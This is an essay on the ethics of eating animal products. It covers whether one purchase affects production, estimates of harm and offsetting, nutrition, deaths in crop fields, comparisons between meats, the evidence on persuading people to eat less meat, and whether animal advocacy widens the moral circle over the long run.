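Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, objects that a buyer's chance of reaching the threshold can be far smaller than this. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour, who burns them in his stove. If sales passed 18,000, Richard would print 25,000 the next month. Crossing that threshold would add 5,000 T-shirts, but the chance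 that any one purchase crosses it is much lower than 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect of buying a T-shirt is close to zero.

Budolfson thinks slack in the meat supply chain absorbs a single customer's choice, because shops and wholesalers reliably have some meat left over, which they sell for pet food or animal feed. He compares the customer to a voter in a state where one candidate is far ahead. He adds that ranchers mostly raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, so a price change of one cent would hardly change how many they raise.

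He is right that a threshold doesn't guarantee an expected effect of one, but a customer who knows Richard's T-shirt sales figures can tell that the threshold is far away. McMullen and Halteman (2018) point out in *Against Inefficacy Objections* that shoppers know nothing like this about their supermarket, let alone its suppliers. Knowing that some meat is wasted doesn't help them work out how close the threshold is. If the shop reorders only after its spare chickens run down, those chickens are just a large batch. If it wastes the same amount however much it sells, one fewer sale must eventually reduce its orders.

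Budolfson also stipulates that the T-shirts disintegrate within a month, so an unsold one has no effect on the next print run. Votes likewise don't carry over to the next election. But a chicken that nobody buys today is still in stock when the shop places its next order, so a purchase that misses one threshold brings a later threshold closer.

Most farmers can ignore a small fall in price, but the least profitable can't. McMullen and Halteman describe an industry with thin margins, where lower demand leads some growers to lose a contract or wait longer for their next flock. A large broiler grower raises about 329,000 birds a year, or roughly 900 a day. If the smallest possible adjustment is to delay a delivery by one day, a shopper has about a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds.

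Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, reach a similar conclusion without needing to know where the thresholds are. They start from an estimate that a million extra chicken purchases, scattered across the United States, would lead farms to raise about 760,000 more chickens. That total is the sum of what each successive purchase adds, so the average purchase adds 0.76 of a chicken. Some purchases may add almost nothing, but only if others add more than 0.76. A shopper who believes her purchase adds nothing therefore needs a reason to think it is unusual. An employee who knows the shop's ordering rules might have such a reason, but most customers don't.

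They also examined an example that Andrew Chignell designed to favour Budolfson's side, in which a restaurant chain hasn't changed its monthly chicken order in ten years. They calculated that even in this case, each chicken bought adds more than 0.08 of a chicken to production.

The average is below one because a fall in demand lowers the price slightly, and other people then buy more. Tomasik (2009), in *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*, reports estimates that Norwood and Lusk made for their book:

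| If someone gives up | Total output falls by |
|---|---|
| One egg | 0.91 eggs |
| One pound of chicken | 0.76 pounds |
| One pound of pork | 0.74 pounds |
| One pound of veal | 0.69 pounds |
| One pound of beef | 0.68 pounds |
| One pound of milk | 0.56 pounds |

The effect may be larger in the long run. McMullen and Halteman expect production to eventually fall by nearly as much as consumption, because competition pushes the price back to the cost of production. *How much does consumption affect production?* also argues for a roughly one-to-one effect. The moral argument would be much the same for any ratio between a half and one.

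The philosopher Ted Warfield raises a different doubt, that the economy is too complicated for anyone to trace such effects. Paying a phone bill also supports factory farms if the phone company's staff eat chicken. McMullen and Halteman estimate that $100 spent on a phone bill adds about 1.6 cents to spending on meat and eggs, and the highest estimate they could find was $3.45. Buying chicken therefore supports factory farms far more than paying a phone bill does, although nobody can avoid supporting them altogether.

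A person might also object to taking part in something terrible even if it would happen anyway. Godfrey-Smith (2022) distinguishes being part of the process that leads to an outcome from making a difference to it. On that view, the customer is involved in the chicken's suffering even if the purchase doesn't change what the supermarket orders next. But few people need to rely on this idea, since the evidence suggests that the customer does make a difference on average.

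### Kaufman's forty-three cents

Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist, accepts that his diet affects animals but thinks the effect is too small to be worth the sacrifice. Kaufman (2020), in *Why I'm Not Vegan*, begins with a rough estimate of how many animals are alive on farms at any time to feed one American. He then asks how many years of factory-farmed life he would have to prevent to do as much good as giving one person another year of life. Dividing the first number by the second gives the harm done by a year of eating:

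| Animal | Alive at one time per diet | Animal-years equal to one human year | Harm in human years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 3 | 1,000 | 0.003 |
| Pigs | 1/8 | 100 | 0.00125 |
| Fish | 3 | 100,000 | 0.00003 |
| Cows | 1/8 | 10,000 | 0.00001 |
| Total | 6.25 | | 0.0043 |

Kaufman estimates that a year of human life is worth more than about 230 years of veganism. He puts the cost of giving someone another year of life through GiveWell's top charities at $100, so by his figures a year of veganism does about as much good as donating 43 cents. He gets far more than 43 cents' worth of enjoyment from a year of eating animal products, so he thinks he should keep eating them and put his altruistic effort elsewhere.

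The number of animals isn't the weak point in the moral case. Masley, in *An intro to animal ethics*, calculates that 15 days of the average American diet cause 50 days of chicken life on a factory farm, or 3.3 chickens per person at any given time. Kaufman ignores price effects, but multiplying by 0.76 to account for them would only reduce his answer from 43 cents to 33.

The result depends almost entirely on his exchange rates. In a comment on the essay, Ben West repeated the calculation on the assumption that a year on a farm is as bad for an animal as a year of life is good for a person. With 6.25 animals at $100 each, the harm rises to about $600 a year. Other weights give answers in between:

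| Badness of an animal's year on a farm, as a share of a good human year | Harm from one year's diet |
|---|---|
| Kaufman's rates | $0.43 |
| Neuron ratios, halved (chickens and pigs only) | $0.55 |
| A hundredth for every animal | $6 |
| A tenth for every animal | $63 |
| Rethink Priorities' 2023 medians, halved (without cows) | $66 |
| Equal | $625 |

The halved rows assume that the animals' welfare is halfway between neutral and the worst they can experience. Kaufman's answer is close to the neuron-count answer and about 150 times lower than the one from the 2023 medians.

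Kaufman doesn't defend his rates. Abraham Rowe complained that without a defence they are arbitrary, and that it isn't clear whether Kaufman believes that a pig feels less than a person or that the same pain matters less in a pig. Kaufman replied that he was offering a model in which readers could enter their own numbers, and that most of the public would probably give answers in his range. He may be right about the public. *Speciesism, altruism and the economics of animal welfare* (Lusk and Norwood, 2011) describes a telephone survey that asked Americans whether a new technology should end the suffering of one human or of some number of farm animals. Opinion was evenly split at about 11,500 animals. Kaufman gives chickens more weight than that. But as Rowe says, such surveys aren't evidence of how much animals matter.

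Someone can also accept the highest figure in the table and still agree with Kaufman. West guessed that Kaufman would rather donate $600 than go vegan, and many people who love cheese would make the same choice. The moral weight determines how much harm a diet does, but whether a donation can substitute for changing that diet is a separate question.

One problem is that $100 is what it costs to save a year of human life, not what the year is worth. Suppose a man could enjoy an evening worth $101 to him by taking a year off a stranger's life. It would be odd to call this a good trade just because a $100 donation could save a year of life elsewhere. The low cost shows that donating does a great deal of good, but the harm may still be serious.

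Kaufman's model also assumes that donating and changing one's diet draw on the same limited supply of goodwill, as they do for some people. Nathan Young went vegan for three months and found that working out what to eat took up much of the attention he wanted for other things. Aidan Alexander, who had also found it hard, replied that most people have more slack in their schedules than they admit, and that the effort mostly ends once the habit forms. Someone who misses meat only a little could change their diet without donating less. Another commenter offered to go vegan if somebody donated £10 a week to the Against Malaria Foundation, which suggests that some people would want much more than 43 cents.

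### Paying instead of abstaining

If a donation does more good than a change of diet, a meat eater might donate to make up for the harm. Scott Alexander worked out what this would cost for someone who gets 250,000 calories a year from meat, half from beef and half from chicken. A cow yields about 405,000 calories and a chicken about 3,000, so this diet kills 0.3 cows and 42 chickens a year. Eating only beef would reduce the total to 0.6 animals. Animal charities at the time appeared to save around ten animals per dollar, so someone who ate only beef could offset the harm for six cents a year, and someone who ate both meats for about $4.

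Alexander added a notice in December 2016 that this part of his essay had serious problems, but newer figures still make offsetting look cheap. Three chickens living halfway down the negative part of their range lose the equivalent of 1.5 good chicken-years annually. If a dollar to a cage-free campaign helps ten hens and makes two years of each hen's life 25% better, it gains the equivalent of five good chicken-years. The chickens in an American diet would then cost about 30 cents a year to offset. If a dollar helps only 3.6 hens and improves their lives by only 5%, the cost is about $4. The price doesn't depend on a chicken's moral weight, because both the harm and the benefit are to chickens, so offsetting is more attractive to someone who thinks chickens matter a great deal.

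Many people will still feel that helping some animals doesn't make up for harming others. A driver who knowingly runs over a pedestrian can't put it right by paying for two operations in another country. Similarly, a donation that gets hens out of cages does nothing for the broilers the donor eats. Carbon offsets are easier to accept because someone who emits a tonne of carbon dioxide and removes another tonne leaves the atmosphere as it was. The closest equivalent for meat would be a donation that reduces the number of chickens farms breed by the number the donor eats. A follower of Regan would still object to buying the chicken, because doing so treats an animal as a resource.

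Alexander considered the complaint that offsetting can't work if everybody does it, since many of the charities he had in mind persuaded other people to stop eating meat. He answered that the price of offsetting would rise. Suppose it costs $60 to persuade someone, but nine out of ten people who are persuaded pay $60 to offset instead of changing their diet. Each new vegetarian then costs $600. As offsetting becomes more expensive, people who don't mind vegetables much will find it easier to stop eating meat than to pay.

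A utilitarian has a different reason to be suspicious of offsetting. The donation would do just as much good if the donor also stopped eating chicken, and there is nothing special about bringing one's total effect on animals to zero. If five dollars is enough to offset a diet, fifty would do ten times as much good. The best use of people's money doesn't depend on what they ate, though offsetting might help them feel they have done enough.

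Kaufman replies to Rowe that the argument "X causes harm, so stop doing X" is too demanding. His example is someone who rents a one-bedroom flat for $2,000 a month instead of sharing a two-bedroom flat for $3,000, and who could have saved lives by donating the difference. Kaufman says about six people a year die as a result. (By his own rents, each tenant would save $6,000 a year by sharing, enough to avert between three and four deaths at $1,700 each.) He thinks effective altruists should decide how much they are willing to sacrifice and then choose the sacrifices that do the most good.

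Alexander reaches a similar position in *A Series Of Unprincipled Exceptions*. He finds the argument for putting animals first convincing, but would devote only part of his resources to them and keep the rest for the sake of his sanity. He follows the rule of giving at least 10% of income and not feeling guilty about the remainder, though he doubts he can defend this on principle.

Such a limit makes sense for charity, because there is no end to what a person could give, but it is less convincing as a defence of causing harm. Renting a flat without flatmates doesn't give anyone malaria, whereas buying a chicken helps to bring a suffering bird into existence. Consequentialists such as Kaufman deny that this distinction matters in itself, so his reply works for them. Most other people believe that they owe strangers only limited help but may not hurt them for a minor benefit, however much they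 have given to charity.

### Nutrition, and being honest about it

Going without meat doesn't seem to be dangerous for most adults. The US Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics reviewed the evidence in a 2025 position paper and concluded that well-planned vegetarian and vegan diets can give adults adequate nutrition and may benefit their long-term health. The paper doesn't cover children or women who are pregnant or breastfeeding, although the Academy's 2016 paper did. Planning matters because plants aren't a reliable source of vitamin B12, and vegans can also run short of iron, iodine, calcium and vitamin D.

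Vegan diets also carry health risks. In the EPIC-Oxford study, which followed about 55,000 people in Britain for an average of nearly 18 years, vegans had 43% more fractures than meat eaters and over twice as many hip fractures. This was partly because they weighed less and got less calcium and protein. The study was observational, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap.

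In *EA Vegan Advocacy Is Not Truthseeking, and It's Everyone's Problem* (2023), Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who writes about health and effective altruism, argued that many of the movement's vegan advocates deny or deflect the point that veganism involves trade-offs. She added that people who change their diet without hearing about supplements and blood tests can damage their health. Her complaint was about honesty, and someone can accept it while still thinking that chickens matter a great deal. A fair case for veganism has to account for the people who tried it carefully and felt ill.

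Advocates can also oversell the health benefits. Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, in *Interventions to reduce meat consumption by appealing to animal welfare*, cite many meta-analyses that link heavy meat eating to cancer, heart disease, stroke and early death. Most of that evidence comes from observational studies, and some researchers reject it. *Evaluation of a meta-analysis of the association between red and processed meat* (2021) concludes that a prominent 2019 meta-analysis doesn't support the health effects usually claimed. The moral argument doesn't depend on settling this dispute. It requires only that eating fewer animal products be a small burden for most people, and a person can do that without becoming a strict vegan. Someone who gives up chicken but still drinks milk, for example, has a source of B12 and calcium.

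### Deaths in crop fields

Ploughs and harvesters kill mice, and pesticides kill birds and enormous numbers of insects, so vegan diets also cause animal deaths. In 2003 the animal scientist Steven Davis argued that a diet including grass-fed beef might kill fewer animals than a vegan one. He estimated that a hectare of crops kills 15 wild animals a year and a hectare of pasture half as many. Gaverick Matheny replied that Davis had compared areas of land instead of amounts of food. Matheny estimated that a hectare of crops produces as much protein as ten hectares of grazing for beef. At Davis's estimated death rates, producing that protein would kill 15 animals on cropland and 75 on pasture.

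Bob Fischer, who later led the Moral Weight Project, and Andy Lamey reviewed the evidence in *Field Deaths in Plant Agriculture* (2018). Combining the available estimates gives more than 7 billion animal deaths a year in the United States, but they think this is probably far too high. The studies are few, and some describe unusual conditions, such as plagues of mice in Australia. In one British study, researchers put radio collars on 33 wood mice around harvest time. The harvester killed one, while predators killed 17, many of them after the crop that had hidden them was gone. Whether farmers are responsible for deaths caused by predators is partly a philosophical question, and Fischer and Lamey find that different answers give very different totals.

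Even a high estimate of the number of animals killed in growing crops wouldn't favour the typical American diet, because chickens and pigs eat crops and return only part of that food as meat. *Some Economic Benefits and Costs of Vegetarianism* (Lusk and Norwood, 2009) found that a large shift away from meat would significantly reduce corn production. A field mouse also lives free until it dies, whereas a broiler chicken suffers for most of its six weeks. The objection is stronger against someone who insists that a vegan diet harms no animals, or who refuses beef from cattle that ate almost nothing but grass.

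### Chicken, eggs, pork or beef?

Which animal products a person eats can matter more than how much of them they eat. A pound of beef takes about one nine-hundredth of a cow's life and a pound of poultry about a fifth of a chicken's, according to *the case for a comprehensive meat tax*. Tomasik gives lifespans of 402 days for a beef cow and 42 for a broiler chicken. The table combines these figures and adds rough ones for pork (a pig that lives six months and yields 95 kilograms) and eggs (a hen that lays 300 a year). The emissions figures are from Our World in Data, in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent.

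| One kilogram of | Days of animal life | Emissions (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs | 20 | 5 |
| Chicken | 19 | 10 |
| Pork | 2 | 12 |
| Beef from beef herds | 1 | 99 |

Producing a kilogram of chicken takes 19 times as many days of animal life as producing a kilogram of beef but causes a tenth of the emissions. Those days also differ in quality, and if Norwood is right that beef cattle have good lives, a day of a cow's life may do no harm. Adjusting for how much production falls when someone stops buying each product slightly changes the gaps between meats but not their order.

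Milk causes even less suffering per kilogram, since one cow produces so much of it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2024), in *If You're Going To Eat Animals, Eat Beef and Dairy*, put Rethink Priorities' estimates into a calculator that Tomasik built. He found that a kilogram of chicken causes over 800 times as much suffering as a kilogram of dairy, and a kilogram of eggs over 1,000 times as much. He thinks people shouldn't eat animals at all, but that those who do should at least give up chicken.

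The obvious objection is that beef has high greenhouse gas emissions. In the comments on that essay, Grilo estimated that the average person's food does about 61 times as much harm to farmed animals as all of that person's emissions do to other people. He also cited Kuruc (2023) on whether to cut beef or poultry. Even if a unit of animal welfare counts for only a twentieth of a unit of human welfare, emissions would have to do over $7,000 of damage per tonne before cutting beef came first. The US Environmental Protection Agency proposes a figure of $190.

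Matthew Rendall replied that Grilo had counted only the damage to humans, although most victims of climate change will be wild animals. Grilo had also discounted future damage by 2% a year, which reduces harm a century from now to about 13% of its value. Grilo agreed that the effect on wild animals is probably bad but thought it too uncertain to guide anyone's diet.

The answer again depends on moral weight. If the threshold of $7,000 falls in proportion to the weight, it reaches $190 when a unit of animal welfare counts for a little over a thousandth of a unit of human welfare. Someone with weights as low as Kaufman's might therefore have more reason to give up beef than chicken. At weights close to Rethink Priorities', replacing beef with chicken is a serious mistake. People who want to avoid the conflict can eat beans, or mussels and oysters, which have low emissions and may not feel anything.

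Switching from caged to cage-free eggs may not reduce suffering. In the draft of their book that Tomasik read, Norwood and Lusk point out that cage-free hens lay fewer eggs, so farmers need more hens to produce the same number. If both kinds of hen have bad lives, and a cage-free hen suffers more than about two-thirds as much as a caged one, cage-free eggs cause more suffering in total. The exact threshold depends on how many eggs a hen lays in each system. Buying fewer eggs avoids the problem.

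### Can anyone persuade people to eat less meat?

Even if people ought to eat fewer animal products, getting them to do so may be hard. In *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, Green, Smith and Mathur (2025) pooled 41 studies of 112 interventions, with about 87,000 participants. The interventions included leaflets, documentaries, university lectures and changes to cafeteria menus. Green and colleagues accepted only randomised trials that measured what people ate at least a day after the intervention began, because someone who picks a vegetarian lunch may eat more meat at dinner.

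The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.12. If people's meat intake varied with a standard deviation of 60 grams a day (an invented figure), that would be a reduction of about 4 grams a day. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results lowered the estimate to 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. Appeals to animal welfare had a smaller effect (0.03) than appeals to health (0.08) or the environment (0.09). Changing how cafeterias and menus present food had a larger estimated effect (0.21), but that figure comes from only three estimates.

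Campaigns against red and processed meat alone had a larger effect (0.25), but the studies didn't record whether people ate more chicken or fish instead. If people replaced beef with chicken, each kilogram switched would have added about 18 days of animal life on a farm, so a campaign that succeeds on health or climate grounds could easily leave more animals suffering.

*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Reinstein, Capitán and Jané, 2025) reports that two experts who assessed the meta-analysis for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, were critical on the whole. In *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"* (2025), one of them, Jané, praised the open data but objected to guesswork in converting results to a common scale, poor handling of missing data and the exclusion of small studies. For example, when a paper reported only that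 it had found no effect, Green and colleagues entered 0.01. These are good reasons to doubt the exact average. But when Green and colleagues added 22 weaker studies, the average rose to 0.2, which suggests that less rigorous methods overstate how well persuasion works.

Individual trials fit this pattern of modest or fading effects, with one partial exception. In *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge*, French students who pledged to eat less meat cut their intake more than a control group did during the month. Three months later the difference had disappeared because the control group had cut back as well. The exception is *Replacing meat with alternative plant-based products (RE-MAP)*, a trial with 115 volunteers that offered free meat substitutes, recipes and information for four weeks. At the end of the four weeks, those offered the substitutes ate 63 grams less meat a day than the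 control group, from a starting point of about 130 grams. Four weeks after the free food stopped, the difference was still 39 grams. Providing substitutes may work better than only giving people reasons to eat less meat, though the participants were volunteers and researchers did not track them for longer.

Cafeterias can also stop serving meat for a day. Russo, Gligorić and Moreau (2025), in *Meat-Free Day Reduces Greenhouse Gas Emissions but Poses Challenges for Customer Retention*, found that meat-free days on a university campus lowered the cafeterias' emissions but drove some customers away. If those customers bought chicken sandwiches elsewhere, their leaving would lower the cafeterias' emissions without helping animals.

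These results don't weaken an individual's reasons to eat less chicken, which don't depend on whether other people can be persuaded to do the same. But they matter to a charity deciding how to spend its money. A corporate campaign has to change one company's policy, rather than what thousands of people want to eat, as leaflets must. It can also improve the lives of hens even if people keep buying their eggs.

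## Does work for farm animals widen the moral circle in the long run?

Estimates of hens helped per dollar include only the effects on hens over the next few years. Some advocates think the larger benefit comes much later, because a society that has learned to care about hens will be quicker to care about other beings that are easy to ignore, including some that don't exist yet. If they are right, a cage-free campaign could be worth far more than its benefit to the hens, and even a donor who gives a hen almost no moral weight might have reason to fund it.

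### A bet on the distant future

The fullest version of this argument comes from Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*. It has three premises:

1. Most of the beings who ever live may live in the far future and be of kinds that people ignore by default, such as wild animals on other planets or computer programs that can feel.
2. Values may become very hard to change at some point, perhaps because advanced AI takes over the main decisions and keeps whatever values it has then.
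3. Concern for farm animals makes people likelier to care about those other beings too.

If all three are true, widening the circle now could matter enormously, because the values people hold when values stop changing could determine how vast numbers of future beings live.

The first premise is that the future could contain a very large number of sentient beings. Anthis and Paez mention that 10³⁸ humans might one day live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around ours. Simpler minds would need less energy, so there could be even more of them. Nobody knows whether humanity will spread through space or whether a computer program could feel anything, but the premise requires only a reasonable chance that something like this happens.

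Someone who accepts it might still prefer to work on preventing human extinction, so that there is a future at all. Anthis and Paez reply by asking whether we would create a new world with a 99% chance that everyone in it lives better than the happiest human ever has, and a 1% chance that everyone suffers more than any human ever has. If happiness and suffering cancel out, creating the world is an easy choice. Many people would hesitate, and they have a reason to care about what kind of future we get as well as whether we get one.

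The case for the second premise is that technology tends to advance whatever any one person does, whereas moral progress sometimes reverses. An advocate who acts before values settle might change where they settle, not just how soon. But the premise doesn't specify whose values will count. If a few officials and engineers make the decisions, changing what shoppers think about eggs won't help much. In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave two other reasons for not making values a priority: people revise their values when they think about them further, and groups with opposed values can spend their money cancelling out each other's efforts.

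Someone who gives each premise a 50% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all three together a one in eight chance. With so many lives at stake, even a far smaller chance would dominate the expected value calculation. But so would a tiny chance that a campaign backfires, and only evidence about the third premise could show which chance is larger. The strategy in the third premise also has to work better than the alternatives. Someone whose aim is to protect computer programs that can feel could campaign for them directly, instead of relying on concern for hens to spread to them.

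### Has the circle grown?

William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the British slave trade, also helped found what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. George Thorndike Angell, an American opponent of slavery, founded a similar society in Massachusetts. The philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill opposed slavery and argued for women's equality and moral consideration for animals. Anthis and Paez take such cases as signs that widening the moral circle to include one group makes it easier to include others.

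The cases show that the same people often held both concerns, but not that one concern produced the other. Unusually compassionate people may join several causes. Growing wealth might also have made everyone more generous. Anthis and Paez answer that the slave trade was still highly profitable when Parliament outlawed it in 1807, so moral pressure probably mattered more than economics. That is a good answer for the slave trade, but it doesn't explain why people began to protect animals.

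Britain passed its first law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. But Britain and the other countries that passed such laws in the nineteenth century went on to build factory farms in the twentieth. Anthis and Paez deal with this by distinguishing the moral circle people report from the one their choices imply. They think the reported circle is growing in some societies, but that the implied circle has clearly narrowed, given how many animals now live on factory farms.

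This may be too harsh on modern people. Victorian farmers lacked the vitamins and drugs that later made it possible to keep thousands of hens in one shed. Perhaps people then cared as little about chickens as people do now, but had fewer ways to harm them. Either way, a century of animal protection did not prevent the largest increase in animal suffering that humans have ever caused.

The essayist Gwern Branwen objects to how people judge whether the moral circle has grown. In "The Narrowing Circle", he points out that ancient societies gave a great deal of moral concern to gods, spirits, sacred places and the dead, and that modern societies have dropped nearly all of them. We don't call this narrowing because we think the gods don't exist and the dead can't be harmed. If we count additions to the circle as progress but don't count removals like these as losses, we will almost always find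 that it has grown.

Dropping Zeus from the moral circle corrected a mistake if the circle should include only beings who can feel, but some of the other beings dropped can feel. Anthis and Paez mention that some ancient Roman philosophers included all animals when they discussed natural rights, and that modern philosophers later left them out. Their definition of expansion also doesn't subtract losses. In one of their examples, a society stops caring about a group of 1,000 and starts caring about two groups of 100. Its circle then includes one more group but 800 fewer individuals.

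A society that cares about too many kinds of being may take resources from those with a real claim to them. Anthis and Paez reply that, historically, people have wrongly excluded others far more often than they have wrongly included them. Gwern's point also weakens this reply, because if no gods exist, thousands of years of temples and sacrifices were wrongful inclusion on an enormous scale, and many of the sacrifices were animals. The worry about including too many beings also applies to the soil bacteria that some estimates rank above humanity.

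### Does concern spread from one group to another?

Psychologists can test the third premise more directly than historians can. In 2016, Crimston and colleagues published the Moral Expansiveness Scale, a questionnaire in which participants place 30 entities, including people and animals, in an inner circle of concern, an outer circle, the fringes or outside altogether. These placements score three, two, one and zero points respectively, so the maximum total is 90. Anthis and Paez report that people tend to rank family and friends first, then their own group, people they revere, stigmatised groups and outsiders. The more sentient animals come next, followed by the environment, the less sentient animals, plants and finally villains.

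People with higher totals are more willing to help others at a cost to themselves or their own group. But the total doesn't show which beings a person cares about, which is what the third premise concerns. One person can reach 60 by caring about foreigners and another by caring about forests. The questionnaire also combines how much concern a being deserves with how responsible the participant feels for it. Someone might think hens deserve much better but feel that their treatment is the government's responsibility.

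Concern for one group predicts concern for another, on average. Lucius Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber developed a scale to measure speciesism and tested it in five studies. People who agreed more with statements that animals count for less also tended to score higher on racism, sexism and homophobia, and to be more comfortable with some groups dominating others.

The same research gives a reason to doubt that a campaign for farm animals would make concern spread to other groups. People's speciesism scores changed little over four weeks. Perhaps a lasting trait, such as a liking for hierarchy, shapes what someone thinks of both pigs and immigrants. In that case, changing their view of pigs might not change their view of immigrants or insects.

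An experiment by Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson, published in 2010, comes closer to testing cause and effect. Some participants read about how animals resemble humans. Afterwards they saw immigrants as more fully human, and this went along with more empathy and less prejudice. This is evidence that concern can spread, but it spread from animals to humans, within one session. The long-term argument depends on concern spreading from hens to less familiar creatures and lasting for generations.

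Everyday life suggests that concern for one kind of animal may not spread to others, even similar ones. Anthis and Paez note that people in the West find eating dogs repellent but hardly discuss the welfare of fish. Centuries of affection for dogs haven't done much for pigs either. Concern for hens may therefore not extend to computer programs, which resemble hens far less than pigs resemble dogs.

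Research on children is more encouraging for advocates. In two studies with 622 participants, Matti Wilks, Caviola and two colleagues asked adults and children aged five to nine whether they would save some number of humans or some number of dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults would save one human over even 100 dogs or pigs. The children often chose several dogs over one human, and most chose ten pigs. Many valued one dog's life as much as one person's.

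Wilks and her colleagues conclude that people probably learn from others, and fairly late, to rank humans so far above animals. If so, a different upbringing might prevent it. But the children in the study already showed some of the usual favouritism, since they valued pigs less than dogs. The study also doesn't show whether adults have picked up a prejudice or learned something true, for example that a person has more to lose by dying than a pig has.

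### From attitudes to meals

A wider circle helps animals only if it changes what people do. Caviola and his colleagues found that speciesism scores predicted whether people would give money or time to help animals, and whether they chose a snack containing meat. But these were small choices made during a study, and the national figures are less encouraging. Anthis and Paez cite a survey in which 87% of US adults agreed that farm animals feel pain and discomfort about as much as humans do. Yet the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5–6% since 1999.

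The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can believe that a chicken feels pain and, like Caplan, think the pain hardly matters. People also support legal standards that they don't follow when they shop. In 2016, about 78% of voters in Massachusetts supported a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from tightly confined animals, and most of those voters had presumably been buying such products. There are limits to what people will vote for, though. In 2022, about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming.

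Behaviour may also shape attitudes. Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian gave people either dried beef or nuts and then asked them about animals. Those who ate beef expressed concern for fewer animals and thought a cow deserved less moral consideration. People may protect themselves from guilt by lowering their opinion of the animal. If so, someone who gives up meat for any reason could find it easier to care about cows, while someone who buys cage-free eggs still has a motive not to think about hens. The study measured only what people said just after a snack, but it bears on a long-running dispute among animal advocates.

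### Reform against abolition

*EA Should Invest in Animal Liberation and Diet Change Advocacy*, a September 2026 post on the EA Forum, reopened that dispute. Alistair Currie, who welcomed the post in the comments, thinks effective altruism has pushed animal advocacy so far towards welfare reforms that the liberation movement no longer dares to say what it believes. If he is right, the reforms could make the moral circle less likely to widen even while they help hens, because the public never hears anyone say that animals aren't ours to use.

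Nick Laing, the critic of Rethink Priorities' moral weights, suggested in a comment asking whether any justice movement has won without being a justice movement. Perhaps none has, but some uses of animals have ended without one. Cars and tractors replaced most working horses in rich countries without anyone first having to persuade farmers that horses had rights. Cheap meat substitutes could replace chickens in the same way. That would end a great deal of suffering, but it wouldn't make anyone more likely to care about the next kind of being.

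The same month, the Beyond Cage Free open letter called on effective altruists and donors from the AI industry to move their funding from welfare reforms to plant-based campaigns. Anita Krajnc, a co-founder of the Plant Based Treaty, leads the initiative, and its supporters include the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine. The letter proposes a different measure of success, the total number of animals in the food system. Cage-free campaigns do badly by that measure, because farms need more cage-free hens to produce the same number of eggs. The letter adds that cage-free eggs need more land and cause more emissions.

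But people may buy fewer eggs if the price rises. Faunalytics' *The Animal Agriculture Industry's Perspective On Advocates & Cage-Free Reforms* reviewed a small sample of trade publications and found growing concern that these reforms raise production costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cage-free hens lay 5% fewer eggs, that the eggs cost 30% more, and that people buy 0.2% fewer eggs for each 1% rise in price. Sales then fall by 6%, and farms need 0.94/0.95, or about 99%, as many hens as before. If the eggs cost only 10% more, sales fall by 2% and farms need about 3% more hens. The reforms could therefore raise or lower the number of hens.

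Counting animals alone also leads to strange advice, such as favouring cages over aviaries and beef over chicken. The letter advocates replacing eggs with beans, which avoids both problems, but campaigns for eating less meat have rarely changed diets much.

The letter also disputes that the reforms help hens at all. It quotes a white paper in which the animal rights group PETA judges hens' welfare in cage-free systems to be "either marginally improved, unchanged, or, in some respects even worsened". Cage-free hens do catch more infections. In *A Fork in the Road*, Rayane Laddi, who signed the letter and interviewed Krajnc for Laddi (2026), goes further and says there is evidence that the campaigns don't help anyone.

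Schuck-Paim and Alonso's estimates of hours spent in pain support the opposite conclusion. Even the endorsements that PETA (2026) collected for the white paper don't all support its conclusion. The neuroscientist Lori Marino praises the paper for demanding abolition instead of compromise. The veterinary scientist Andrew Butterworth agrees with much of it, but his reason is that cages of any type give hens too little to do, which is an argument for getting hens out of cages.

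### Momentum or complacency?

Even if reforms help hens now, they could prolong animal farming by making customers comfortable with it. A shopper who sees "cage-free" on a box may feel that somebody has dealt with the problem. Reformers instead expect each success to make the next demand easier to win. Researchers at Sentience Institute, where Anthis works, found this momentum argument more convincing than the complacency argument, though they added that this doesn't mean the momentum argument is highly likely to be right.

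Some evidence suggests that campaigners keep going after they win a reform. The Open Wing Alliance began by campaigning for laying hens and now campaigns for broilers as well, according to Open Philanthropy's *How the Open Wing Alliance has helped free hundreds of millions*. This doesn't show whether the public thought the egg reforms were enough, and the alliance's method doesn't depend on public sympathy. It told the supermarket chain Carrefour to expect hostile advertising and protesters in chicken costumes if it refused to change its egg suppliers. A company can give in to such threats without its managers or customers caring any more about hens.

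British opponents of slavery faced a similar choice. In 1823 the House of Commons adopted a policy of improving conditions for enslaved people in the colonies, for example by ending the flogging of women. Colonial assemblies resisted, many campaigners gave up on gradual change and demanded immediate emancipation, and Parliament passed an abolition act in 1833. Reformers can cite this as a case where improvement led to abolition within ten years, though abolitionists can reply that it did so only because the policy of improvement failed.

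The two sides also disagree about which reasons to give the public. Beyond Cage Free calls for campaigns that help the climate, public health and animals together, while Sentience Institute's researchers favour talking mainly about animals. If the goal is to reduce the number of chickens on farms, the better message is the one that changes more diets. In trials, appeals to health and the environment have done slightly better than appeals to animal welfare. But someone who gives up beef to protect their heart hasn't yet widened their moral circle. If the long-term argument is right, a message about animals could be better even if it changes fewer diets.

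### Technology that farmers want to buy

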